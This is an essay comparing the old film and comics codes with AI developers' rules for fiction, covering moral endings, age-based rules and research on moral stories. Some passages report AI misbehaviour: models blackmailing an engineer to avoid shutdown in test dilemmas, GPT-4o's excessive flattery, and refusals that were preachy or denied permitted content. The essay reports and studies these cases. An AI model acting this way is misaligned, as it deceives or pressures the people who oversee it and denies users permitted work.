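Comics labels had a similar commercial origin. In 1986 the distributor Diamond complained to publishers about adult comics and asked them to identify the contents clearly when shops ordered. DC then divided its titles into those for "mature readers" and for everyone. Its guidelines called for an accurate picture of sexual diversity, but Deverell argues that in practice they confined gay characters to the mature titles. A label can therefore affect which characters appear in stories for a general audience, even without a rule about plots.

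### Habits that outlasted the rules

Some film-makers of the 1970s seem to have had the old rules in mind as they broke them. History Today points to the sympathetic criminals in *Badlands*, *The Godfather* and *Dog Day Afternoon*, and argues that by deliberately defying the Code, these films acknowledged its influence. But film-makers can have many other reasons to make criminals sympathetic, and the examples are only a few famous films.

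Tian and colleagues compared the plots of recent films with plots written by GPT-4. Trouble followed by recovery was still the most common shape among the films, long after the codes stopped requiring moral endings, but many films ended with the main character's fortunes falling. Without a matching count of older films, we can't tell how much the end of the Code changed film plots.

Public pressure can have an effect similar to that of a code. In 1976 a coalition that included parent-teacher groups and the American Medical Association began publicizing which companies advertised on violent television programs and threatened a boycott. MacCarthy reports that advertisers moved their money and that the networks added no new action shows for the 1977–78 season. The coalition declared victory and turned to other causes, and by the mid-1980s action shows were back.

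## Do AI developers' rules for fiction amount to a content code?

AI developers have no shared code for fiction and no office like Joseph Breen's to review stories. Each company writes its own rules for everything its assistant does, from programming to medical questions, and a small part of those rules covers fiction.

### OpenAI's rules

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Each rule has a level of authority. Users can't override the rules at the top two levels, though OpenAI can vary some of them by product or by the user's age. Most of the other rules are defaults. Users can lift the weakest defaults, called guidelines, without explicitly asking. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

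In the October 2025 version, the only content OpenAI bans in every circumstance is sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real". Models also should not write erotica or "extreme gore", except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where it is appropriate. OpenAI's examples show that "artistic" does not cover every story. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should keep the tension between the characters but leave out the explicit details. In another example, the model offers a version of a scene that "fades to black".

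The rules on crime mainly concern instructions. A model must not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine in any context, so a story about a drug cook could not include the quantities and temperatures. The rules on swearing are looser than the film code, under which Breen objected to the word "lousy". They allow swearing where it clearly fits, and one approved answer is a rap about cats with an obscenity in every line.

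The model may also translate, paraphrase or correct user-supplied text that it would not write itself, as long as it adds nothing disallowed. For example, it could fix the grammar in a novelist's explicit scene but not extend the scene.

In its guideline on creativity, OpenAI asks its models for "delightful surprise" and asks them not to always choose "the safest or most predictable option". It discourages clichés and purple prose in another guideline. A model that followed both would write few stories with stock characters, such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

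### Preaching to users and preaching in stories

OpenAI also writes, in a section on refusals, that responses "should never be preachy". In one of the section's bad examples, a user asks for racist jokes and the assistant lectures them on treating everyone with kindness. A more general guideline discourages patronizing and judgmental language. Both rules concern how the assistant talks to the user, and neither mentions narrators who explain the moral of a story, so a model could follow both and still write moralizing fiction.

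The Model Spec comes close to prescribing a story's attitude toward a few subjects. It bars models from writing anything that praises or endorses violent extremism, though they may discuss it critically or factually in settings such as journalism and education. It lets them depict hatred of protected groups in critical, analytical or educational contexts, as long as the depiction does not "endorse or legitimize" that hatred. Read strictly, these rules would require a novel narrated by a persuasive fascist to signal disapproval of the narrator's views. The Comics Code had a similar rule, which allowed evil only to illustrate a moral issue, but it applied to all wrongdoing.

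One of OpenAI's examples resembles the Production Code's compensating moral values. A user requests a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher. In the approved reply, the model refuses, then offers a story without sexual detail that explores "the psychological, ethical, and legal consequences". The offer is sensible, and the user can decline it. But a model might learn from many such examples that stories about wrongdoing should be about its consequences, and then apply this to a story about one brother stealing from another, though nobody has tested whether this happens.

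### Anthropic's preference for judgment

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave. They keep a few absolute prohibitions but "generally favor cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". They argue that rules make behavior predictable and violations easy to spot, but can lead to bad results in unforeseen situations. They want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults", and they consider excessive caution a real problem.

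Askell and colleagues' other reason for limiting rules may matter more for fiction. Their current understanding is that training a model in even a narrow behavior can change its general idea of what kind of assistant it is. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the user, Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. This example is not about fiction, but a model that has learned to add advice to difficult answers might similarly start adding it to stories.

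Relying on judgment also makes it harder to object to a particular result. A writer can point to a rule's wording to argue that a model misapplied it, but has less to point to when arguing that the model showed poor judgment. Askell and colleagues concede that their approach gives up some predictability and transparency.

Neither company's document requires stories in general to punish wrongdoing or end with a lesson.

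### Adults and teenagers

Hollywood's code applied to every film partly because adults and children watched the same ones. An AI developer can set different rules for each group if it knows which users are adults. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI committed itself to people's freedom to "create with AI without arbitrary restrictions". That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT that would allow erotica.

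OpenAI delayed the adult mode twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date in September.

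The rules for teenagers became stricter over the same period. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. It instructs the model to refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay", in which the user acts out a story with the model. In August 2026 the company launched a separate version of ChatGPT for this age group. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 and anyone its software estimates to be under 18.

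OpenAI acknowledges that the software can make mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that testing by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, found in October that the promised protections were not working properly.

OpenAI now has something like a rating system without an adults-only category. Teenagers get stricter rules, but adults have not gained the freedom that the age checks were supposed to make possible. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager may have less freedom than before. Unlike the old film and comics codes, which also dictated how a story ended, these rules only restrict what it shows.

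### Do models follow the rules?

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They divided the rules into 118 statements, such as an instruction to be rationally optimistic. They used GPT-4.1 to generate situations that tested each statement, for example a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. They kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all, and had three models judge whether the answers complied.

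Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 74% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 79%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 64%, but on rules that Google's researchers wrote for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot from 2022, so its score doesn't measure how well it follows rules written for Gemini.

The researchers chose prompts to produce both good and bad answers, so these percentages are not rates for everyday use. They also tested older models and an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports broad improvement in the company's own tests since then, though a small part of that improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

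The results on refusals are the most relevant to moralizing. At the time, OpenAI wanted refusals to be about a sentence long and never preachy, and its own models mostly complied. Claude models did better on OpenAI's rules overall but poorly on this one, because their refusals were often long and included comments that could seem judgmental. So a developer can probably train a model not to preach when it refuses. But a model could score 100% on such a test and still end every story with a lesson, since no rule forbids it.

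### Pressure that nobody wrote down

If the rules don't require moral endings, the tendency toward them may be an unintended effect of training. In a well-documented case outside fiction, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery. Ahmed and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation, which cited a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

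OpenAI writes that training can "inadvertently teach behavior inconsistent with the Model Spec", and that it treats this as a serious bug. OpenAI could recognize flattery as a bug because it had a rule against it. A habit of explaining the moral of a story breaks no specific rule, so developers may be slower to notice it or to think it needs fixing.

Similarly, models in the Moral RolePlay test often turned scheming villains into shouting bullies, though none of the rules described here calls for this.

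The written rules may still contribute indirectly. OpenAI wants its assistant to be "generally hopeful and positive" and lets it tell users that it loves humanity. OpenAI adds that optimism doesn't mean putting a cheerful spin on things, and its examples are conversations, such as one with a user who is bad at drawing faces. But if training in one setting affects behavior in others, as Askell and colleagues believe, a model that has learned to be hopeful with users may also become hopeful on behalf of its characters. The rule about hopefulness would then lead to hopeful endings, even though nobody wrote a rule about endings.

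The developers' rules clearly do not require moral endings. Some of the habit could also come from the human writing that base models learn from, since human narrators often comment on their themes too, so it is only plausible that post-training encourages moral endings as an unintended side effect.

### Comparison with the old codes

| | Film and comics codes | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A trade association, for all its members | Each developer, along with the people and models that judge answers in training |
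| What is written down | Rules on content, attitudes and outcomes | Rules on content and on how the assistant behaves |
| Required outcomes | Punishment, remorse or the triumph of good | None for stories in general |
| Bargaining and appeal | Studios could negotiate, comics publishers much less | Users can change the request or edit the story, but not the training |
| Producers | Several large studios and about 30 comics publishers, with many writers | A few widely used models |
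| Audience | The general public, including children | Usually the person who asked |

AI developers' rules for fiction are not a content code in the full sense, because the industry didn't adopt them jointly and they don't cover how stories turn out. They are more like the house rules of separate publishers, who decide what they will print but leave the plot to the author.

However, an assistant is often the author as well as the publisher. Breen's office reviewed scripts by many writers, who brought their own ideas and tried to get around him, but a model's habits can appear in the stories of everyone who uses it. Switching to another company's model may not help much, since models from different companies write similar stories even though the companies have no agreement to do so.

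Users also have less bargaining power than a Hollywood producer had. Hal Wallis could invite Breen's staff to a meeting, while a user can argue only with the model, whose answers may not reflect its maker's plans. In a forum post titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.*, one user complained that ChatGPT had said explicit content would never be allowed, although Altman had just announced that it would be.

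OpenAI reports that any employee can propose a revision to its written rules, that people from many departments approve the final text, and that public criticism has led to many changes. This process is more open than Breen's private letters, but it works best for people who object to a particular rule. It is less useful to someone who is tired of moral endings, because no written rule calls for them.

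The case for restricting everyone was stronger under the film and comics codes, because any child with the money could see a film or buy a comic. An assistant usually writes a story for one person, who has chosen the subject. The case for restricting that story to protect children depends on the person's age, which is why age checks have become important.

The two kinds of pressure also seem to affect stories in opposite ways. Under the Production Code, films hinted at what they could not show and could convey a moral through a character's fate without stating it. OpenAI's rule on erotica encourages the same kind of hint, such as a fade to black where Hitchcock cut to fireworks. But models are more likely than human authors to say what a story means. One possible reason is that writers benefited from hiding what a censor would remove, whereas preference training may reward a model for making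 a story's merits obvious to a judge who is looking for them.

### When a prompt can change the default

Calling these rules a code may seem an exaggeration, since users can ask for something else. A studio that defied Breen risked losing its theaters, but a user who wants an open ending needs only to add a sentence to the request. OpenAI describes its defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Users can also edit the result. For example, deleting the last two sentences of the longer ending for Pat and Col produces exactly the shorter one.

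This answers the complaint to the extent that such requests work. Researchers have tried prompting models for more varied writing, and the prompts helped only in part.

None of those experiments measured how often the stories moralized. Asking a model to leave out the lesson might work better than asking it to be original, because the request specifies what to omit. Researchers could test this by giving models the same story prompts with and without that request, then checking the narrator's comments and the characters' fates for moral lessons. If moralizing fell to the level found in human stories, the models' default moralizing would be a minor inconvenience for anyone who knew how to change it.

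Many users would not know, however. Comics publishers had read their code and could decide whether the seal was worth it. Someone who asks an assistant for one story and gets a moral may assume that this story needed one. The moral may also be built into the plot. If Col confesses at the altar, the user can't remove it by deleting two sentences and has to ask for, or write, a different ending.

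## Does a stated moral make fiction better or safer?

An unrequested moral would be easier to defend if it made a story safer, by discouraging readers from copying what the characters do, or better as fiction. The film and comics codes rested mostly on the argument from safety, which assumed that audiences, and children above all, imitate what stories reward.

### What films did to schoolchildren

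Between 1928 and 1933 the Payne Fund, a private foundation, paid for the largest American investigation of that assumption. According to the *International Review of Educational Cinematography* (1934), psychologists and sociologists from several universities studied how films affected children's attitudes, emotions and conduct.

Peterson and Thurstone, in *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, gave questionnaires to students in small Illinois towns, showed them a film at the local theater and repeated the questionnaires the next morning. One questionnaire paired 13 kinds of offender, such as a gambler and a bank robber, and asked which of each pair deserved the harsher punishment. In Mendota, 240 students judged gamblers much more harshly after seeing *Street of Chance*, a film about a likable gambler. In Princeton, 254 students saw *Hide Out*, which critics had attacked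 for its portrayal of a college bootlegger, and their views of bootlegging and Prohibition did not change.

Films could change opinions. After watching *Son of the Gods*, which has admirable Chinese characters, students in another town thought considerably better of Chinese people. But neither film about a lawbreaker made students more tolerant of lawbreaking. The result for *Street of Chance* may even support the codes, since the gambler is shot at the end. The researchers didn't test a version in which he gets away, so they couldn't tell whether the ending mattered. They also didn't measure whether the films changed students' behavior.

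In *Movies and Conduct*, Blumer studied behavior by collecting moviegoers' accounts of their experiences. Many described copying hairstyles, mannerisms and ways of courting from films. Blumer called the study exploratory and did not compare films with other influences on young people. A 1933 magazine article, *Minds Made by the Movies*, was less cautious and promised readers findings on how the screen "conditions behavior".

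Blumer also doubted that a moral made a film safer. He thought that "running a moral through it" could make questionable conduct seem acceptable, because the respectable theme would affect how viewers saw the details around it. By this reasoning, a film about a party girl who repents might make the parties look respectable too. This was his interpretation, not a measured result, but it suggests that the Production Code's compensating moral values could have backfired.

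### Wertham's cases

In his book against comics, *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), Fredric Wertham quoted many children he and his colleagues had treated, but he included no notes or bibliography. Almost no researchers could see his files until 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, then compared them with the book. In a 2012 article, quoted in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Wertham, Fredric*, she concluded that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

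The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* reports that Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old called Dorothy. He did not mention that she had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away from home, or that he had never met her. He also described one boy as especially devoted to Batman, although his notes show that the boy preferred Superman, *Crime Does Not Pay* and war comics.

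Another patient, 15-year-old Carlisle, appears in the book as what seem to be five different boys. Carlisle did say that a comic titled *Crime Must Pay the Penalty* had taught him about burglaries and holdups. If his account is right, a moral printed on the cover did not stop him from using the story to learn about crime. Wertham omitted Carlisle's remark that he had also learned about robbery from films.

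Wertham's argument would have been weak even if his quotations had been accurate. Market surveys found that more than 90% of American children and more than 80% of teenagers read comics, so most young offenders would have been comics readers even if comics had no effect on them. Wertham needed to show that offenders read more comics, or different ones, than similar children who stayed out of trouble.

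None of this proves that comics were harmless. Tilley wrote in a 2013 Boing Boing essay that some of the evidence she checked was unaltered. A Comics Beat article defending Wertham argues that he was describing indirect effects on society as a whole, not a direct path from a comic to a crime. Such effects are possible, but a collection of individual cases is a poor way to detect them.

### Do people copy what stories reward?

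The psychologist Albert Bandura tested the codes' assumption more directly in 1965. He showed nursery-school children a short film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. The attacker was rewarded in one version, punished in another, and neither in the third. Children who had seen the punishment copied the attack least. But when the experimenter offered treats for showing what the adult had done, the differences disappeared. Seeing the punishment had made children less willing to copy the attack, but it hadn't stopped them from learning it.

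This supports the codes only in part. A bad ending may discourage imitation for a while, but the child still knows how to do what the film showed and can do it later if given a reason. The film was also a brief demonstration with hardly any story.

Reviews of later research find that stories can modestly influence people. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis of stories written to persuade found correlations of about 0.2 between exposure to a story and readers' beliefs, attitudes and intentions. Very few of the studies measured behavior. Research on violent entertainment has concentrated on video games. A 2018 review by Anna Prescott and colleagues linked violent games to slightly more physical aggression later, but researchers still disagree about whether the effect is large enough to matter. These reviews don't show whether punishing a villain, or stating that villainy is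 wrong, changes these effects.

### Moral tales and honesty

Children's stories about lying provide a closer test. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), Lee, Talwar and colleagues asked 268 Canadian children aged 3 to 7 to guess toys from their sounds. The experimenter put out a toy whose sound gave no clue, told the child not to look and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that most children peeked. The experimenter returned, read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked.

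Some children heard "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", in which George admits cutting down the tree and his father praises him for telling the truth. Others heard "Pinocchio" or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", and a control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. Only the George Washington story clearly increased confessions. About half of the children who had peeked confessed after hearing it, compared with about 30% in the control group.

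In a second experiment, the researchers changed the ending so that George lies and his father takes away his ax. This version had no clear effect. The praise for honesty seems to have mattered more than the character or the setting.

Later studies disagree about how far this result extends. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used stories about Chinese historical figures. *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour* (Liang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) tested older children. *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?* (Aydin, 2024) found nearly the opposite result in Turkey.

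| Study | Children | Story that rewards honesty | Story that punishes lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Canada, 3 to 7 | More confessions | No clear effect |
| Sai and colleagues | China, 5 to 6 | More confessions | No clear effect |
| Liang and colleagues | China, 7 to 11 | More honesty, except at 11 | No clear effect |
| Aydin | Turkey, 4 to 5 | No clear effect | Less lying after "Pinocchio" only |

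In the study by Sai and colleagues, 13 of 36 children confessed after the story that rewarded honesty, compared with 3 of 36 in the control group. Sai and colleagues also cite a Romanian study in which neither kind of story helped. Liang and colleagues counted children who had never peeked as honest, so the result may partly reflect what the children did before they heard a story. NUS's *Tails of truth* (2025), a Singapore study of stories with humanlike animals, reports an effect at ages 3 to 4 but not at 5 to 6.

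The timing of the stories may explain the Turkish result. Aydin told them before the children had a chance to peek, whereas the other researchers in the table told them afterwards. A child who has already cheated may take a story about punishment as a reason to keep quiet. The codes were meant for children who had not yet done anything wrong, so Aydin's study is closer to their situation. But one study of 176 children is weak support for a rule that every criminal must be punished.

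These experiments mostly compare plots. They are weaker evidence on whether stating the lesson helps, because Lee and colleagues asked every child whether lying was OK and asked them all to tell the truth. The most relevant study, *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty* (Ding, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), tested 383 children and found that a story in which honesty is rewarded made them more honest only when the experimenter encouraged them to be like its hero. Young children may need an adult to connect the story with their own situation, but Sai and colleagues found an effect without such encouragement, so it may not always be necessary.

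All these studies measured one small lie soon after the story. We don't know whether a moral tale makes a child more honest a month later.

### Adults and stated messages

There is less evidence about adults. A 1997 review by Daniel O'Keefe found that ordinary persuasive messages work better when they state their conclusion, but fiction may be different. Researchers who study persuasion through stories often suggest that absorbed readers argue less with what they read, and that an obvious lesson reminds them that someone is trying to persuade them. Few experiments have compared the same story with and without its moral, so it is uncertain which effect is stronger.

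Moral reminders do not reliably change adults' behavior either. A 2008 study found that people cheated less after trying to list the Ten Commandments. Nineteen laboratories repeated the study with 4,674 participants and could not reproduce the result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*. Participants recalled commandments rather than reading a story, but commandments do state morals explicitly.

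### Moral stories as training data

Explained morals have had a clearer benefit in training AI models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misconduct by Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained experimental models on about 12,000 AI-written stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration explains its reasons and state of mind. The stories were not about blackmail, but adding them to other documents about how Claude should behave cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

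In a separate experiment, training on examples of good conduct reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good conduct often works better than only demonstrating it. They are unsure what makes the stories effective and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

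This evidence doesn't show how stories affect human readers, since reading a story doesn't change a person as directly as training changes a model. Training on thousands of stories that explain their ethical reasoning might also lead a model to put more of that reasoning into its own fiction. Kutasov and colleagues did not report testing this.

### The case of a charming murderer

The other possible defense is that a moral makes fiction better. Writers and philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and Patricia Highsmith's novel *The Talented Mr. Ripley* (1955) is a good test of their positions. Tom Ripley goes to Italy to persuade a rich young man, Dickie Greenleaf, to come home. He kills Dickie, takes his name and clothes, kills a friend of Dickie's who suspects him, and ends up with Dickie's money. Many readers find themselves hoping he will get away with it, and he does. The 1960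 film adaptation, *Purple Noon*, ends with the police about to catch him, which Highsmith disliked as a concession to public morality.

In *The Poetic Principle* (1850), Edgar Allan Poe attacked "the heresy of *The Didactic*", the belief that a poem should teach a moral and that readers should judge it by that moral. He thought a poem should exist for its own sake. He allowed prose tales to aim at truth, but he disliked allegory when it distracted readers from the story, and accepted a further meaning only if it stayed beneath the surface. In his story "The Cask of Amontillado", a murderer describes his crime fifty years later, still unpunished, and a closing remark on the evils of revenge would ruin the story.

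Leo Tolstoy would probably have condemned *Ripley*. In *What Is Art?* (1898) he defined art as passing on a feeling, and he thought the best art of his time spread feelings of brotherhood. By this standard he rejected all his own fiction except two stories. One of them, "God Sees the Truth, But Waits", is about a merchant who spends 26 years in Siberia for another man's murder, then meets the murderer and forgives him. If *Ripley* makes readers enjoy a killer's success, Tolstoy's theory implies that Highsmith's skill makes the novel worse, because it spreads a bad feeling more effectively. Adding a sentence against murder would not help unless it changed what readers felt.

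The novelist John Gardner also wanted fiction to be moral, but he objected to preaching. In *On Moral Fiction* (1978) he argued that a serious writer follows believable characters honestly to test ideas about how to live, and may discover that the original idea was wrong. A didactic writer starts with the answer. Gardner might have disliked a novel that offers so little to admire, but adding a moral on the last page would not have resolved his objection.

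### When a moral flaw is an artistic flaw

Since the 1990s, philosophers have mostly debated the narrower question of whether a moral flaw in a work also makes it worse as art. Autonomists say it doesn't. Oscar Wilde wrote in the preface to *The Picture of Dorian Gray* that books are well written or badly written, and that is all. James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean's *Moderate Autonomism* (1998) defends a milder version. Critics can judge a work morally as well as artistically, but the two judgments are separate, so *Ripley* could be both corrupting and excellent.

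Noël Carroll answers that a moral flaw is sometimes an artistic one. In *Moderate Moralism* (1996) he points out that a story relies on its audience to feel pity, anger, admiration or other emotions. If a story depends on admiration that morally sensitive readers cannot give, it fails by its own standards. Carroll's example is Bret Easton Ellis's *American Psycho*, a satire whose violence kept many readers from seeing the humor. By this test, *Ripley* succeeds if morally sensitive readers side with Tom, at least while they read. An opponent can reply that the failure is psychological, since the book didn't produce the intended response, and that the immorality only caused that failure.

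Berys Gaut's position, ethicism, is stronger. He argues in *The Ethical Criticism of Art* (1998) that a work is flawed if it calls for an undeserved response, whether or not readers actually respond that way. If *Ripley* calls for delight in murder, that is an artistic flaw, although the novel's suspense and psychological insight may outweigh it. But the same scenes may be a strength if they draw readers into sympathy so that they notice how easily they excused a killer.

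Daniel Jacobson objects that a response can be morally wrong and still fit its object. A cruel joke can be funny even if nobody should laugh at it. So even if it is wrong to enjoy Tom's escape, the escape may still be enjoyable, and Highsmith may still have succeeded as an artist.

Immoralists go further and argue that a moral flaw can improve a work. Matthew Kieran argues in *Forbidden Knowledge* (2003) that people may understand morality better after experiencing bad attitudes from the inside. A reader who has wanted Tom to escape may learn something about self-deception that they could not learn from a condemnation of him. A. W. Eaton argues in *Robust Immoralism* (2012) that the sympathy itself is the achievement, because it is hard to make readers care about someone whose faults are serious and unrepented. A writer who succeeds leaves them in a fascinating conflict with their own values.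 Critics can reply that such a novel isn't immoral if its overall effect is to make readers more aware of their weaknesses.

### Attitude, events and statements

Much of this disagreement depends on what a critic means by an immoral work. A work can depict murder, take an attitude towards it and comment on it outright, and these do not have to agree. Gaut's theory concerns the attitude a work really has, which may differ from the one it claims. His example is a novel that claims to condemn the sexual acts it describes but dwells on them with obvious relish.

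The narrator of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, and never takes it back. The work expresses fury at the way the poor are treated, but a reviewer who checked only its events or its statements would miss this.

Likewise, a publisher could add a final line to *Ripley* saying that crime never pays. The murders and the reader's sympathy would stay the same, and the line might even read as a joke. The ending of *Purple Noon* changes more, because Tom loses everything. But even punishment does not guarantee disapproval, since a viewer could still regret that he is caught.

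The codes were meant to control attitudes as well as events, for example by forbidding sympathy for criminals, but reviewers could more easily check whether a criminal was punished than whether readers sympathized with him. Researchers who study AI-written fiction face a similar problem. The strongest evidence that models moralize concerns what stories say outright, while most of the philosophical arguments concern the attitudes stories express. Under Gaut's ethicism, a story might be better for taking a forgiving view of Col, but that gives a writer no reason to say outright that forgiveness is good.

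These arguments also don't show that narrators should never comment. In George Eliot's *Middlemarch* (1871–72), the narrator begins a chapter with Dorothea, the young heroine, then breaks off to ask "but why always Dorothea?" and turns to the feelings of her cold, elderly husband. The comment is openly moral, but it makes the marriage harder to judge, whereas the comment about Pat at the traffic lights makes his situation easier to judge.

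## What norms for assistant-written fiction can be defended?

A flat ban on moral comment would have spoiled *Middlemarch*, so any norm for AI assistants has to leave room for narrators like Eliot's. A developer could adopt six norms that do so:

1. Add no moral unless the user or the genre asks for one.
2. Let wrongdoers be persuasive, sympathetic or unpunished.
3. Limit the harm a story could do in the real world, not how its plot turns out.
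4. Fit the story to a known audience instead of holding everyone to the rule for children.
5. When declining or softening something, say so outside the story.
6. Make the developer responsible for variety across many stories, instead of demanding it of each one.

### What writers' groups have asked for

The writers' organization PEN America warned in *Speech in the Machine* (July 2023) that rules for chatbots could lead to "excessive restrictions", even if developers only meant to stop false or hateful content. One of its examples is the word "queer", which is a slur in some settings and ordinary in others. A chatbot that avoided the word to be safe could make fiction less true to people's lives.

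PEN America asked whether guidelines could protect people without limiting creative use, but did not propose an answer. Its recommendations to companies, none of which concerns plots, include published audits, ways to appeal automated decisions, and consent and payment for writers whose work trains the models. The subject was still open in 2026, when the writers Ken Liu, Karen Hao and Vauhini Vara discussed the threats and possibilities of AI at PEN America's conference panel *Art Under Threat?*.

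Screenwriters have focused on their working conditions. Under the contract the Writers Guild of America won in 2023, studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive was generated by AI.

In the Freedom to Read Statement of 1953, American librarians and publishers argued that they need not endorse every idea in the books they offer, and that nobody should limit adults to reading considered suitable for adolescents. The first argument supports letting wrongdoers go unpunished in fiction, and the second supports fitting a story to its audience. But librarians offer books by many authors, while an assistant often writes the story, so its developer can't disclaim responsibility as easily.

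By contrast, regulations that China finalized in July 2023 require AI-generated content to "embody the Core Socialist Values", according to PEN America. Such a rule, like the Comics Code's demand for respect towards authority, can affect a story that has no objectionable scenes.

### Reasons for caution

A novelist's charming thief appears in one book, but a popular assistant may create similar thieves for a great many people, and its developer knows little about most of those people. PEN America cites an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. They were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say they held that opinion.

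The participants were writing opinions, not reading fiction, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, it is also a reason to worry about morals, because an assistant that adds the same lesson to everyone's stories could influence many people at once.

Some users are young, and some are in distress without saying so. In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond with support and a crisis line instead of saying where to buy one. A request for a story can contain a similar hint.

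Fiction and poetry can also be a pretext for requesting dangerous information. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for detailed steps, in iambic pentameter, for mailing someone anthrax, and those steps would be just as dangerous in verse as in prose.

All of this justifies care with particular readers and passages, but it gives much weaker support to a general rule that thieves in stories must be caught.

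### Morals on request

Developers already discourage uninvited moralizing in conversation. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and a good answer supplies it without first raising ethical questions the user ought to consider. A story that stops to explain why stealing is wrong gives its reader much the same kind of uninvited lecture.

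However, leaving morals out is also a matter of taste. Readers in the study of kitsch generally enjoyed the model's stories more than the human ones, and many people may like having the moral stated at the end. An assistant that left out morals could impose the preferences of creative-writing workshops on everyone else.

The norm avoids some of this by treating the genre as part of the request, so someone who asks for a fable gets a moral without having to mention it. But if most people who ask for an ordinary story would choose the version with a lesson, the norm would be hard to defend as a default, since a default should be a good guess at what people want.

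### Wrongdoers who get away with it

OpenAI allows its models to argue that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer notes that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths and then makes the case. It would be odd to allow that essay but not a convincing speech by a Stalinist in a novel. OpenAI also lets a model invent official statistics for a satirical article, because nobody reasonably expects them to be true. By the same reasoning, the assistant is not asserting what its characters say.

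A story can endorse what it depicts, though. A recruiter for a violent movement could ask for a story in which joining makes a lonely boy happy. That story would be propaganda even though it contained no instructions.

Requiring punishment would not solve this problem, because a story in which the police shoot the boy might recruit more effectively by making him a martyr. A disclaimer would not solve it either, since OpenAI counts a recruitment pamphlet for the Islamic State, written at a user's request, as a violation even if the model first says it doesn't endorse the group's views. The defensible version of the norm is therefore that a wrongdoer's success is not, by itself, evidence that a story approves of the wrong.

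### Harm outside the story

A thriller in which a poisoner escapes justice endangers no one unless readers could use the book to poison someone. Askell and colleagues rule out content that would give real help to people trying to cause mass deaths, even when the person asking probably has a good reason. They also don't want Claude to help with defamatory claims about real people. Both limits apply whether or not the villain is punished.

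Supporters of a ban on sexual fiction about minors argue that, although an invented child can't be harmed, abusers can use such material to groom real children. A developer can reasonably decide that no story is worth that risk.

Suicide is the hardest subject for this norm. The World Health Organization's 2019 guidance for film-makers advises against showing the method, which limits dangerous detail. But it also recommends characters who find ways to cope, which affects the plot. If a story's outcome can make a vulnerable reader more or less likely to attempt suicide, a developer can't ignore outcomes entirely.

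The norm can allow this exception without becoming a new Production Code, because the exception covers one subject, protects an identifiable group of readers and follows the advice of health experts. A similar exception for theft would need similar grounds, and the experiments with moral tales don't provide them.

### Known and unknown audiences

Fitting a story to its audience is more controversial when the audience is unknown, as it usually is. OpenAI writes in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that ChatGPT will default to the version for under-18s if it is not confident about someone's age, and will give adults ways to verify theirs. Adults who can't or won't verify their age may therefore get the rules meant for teenagers.

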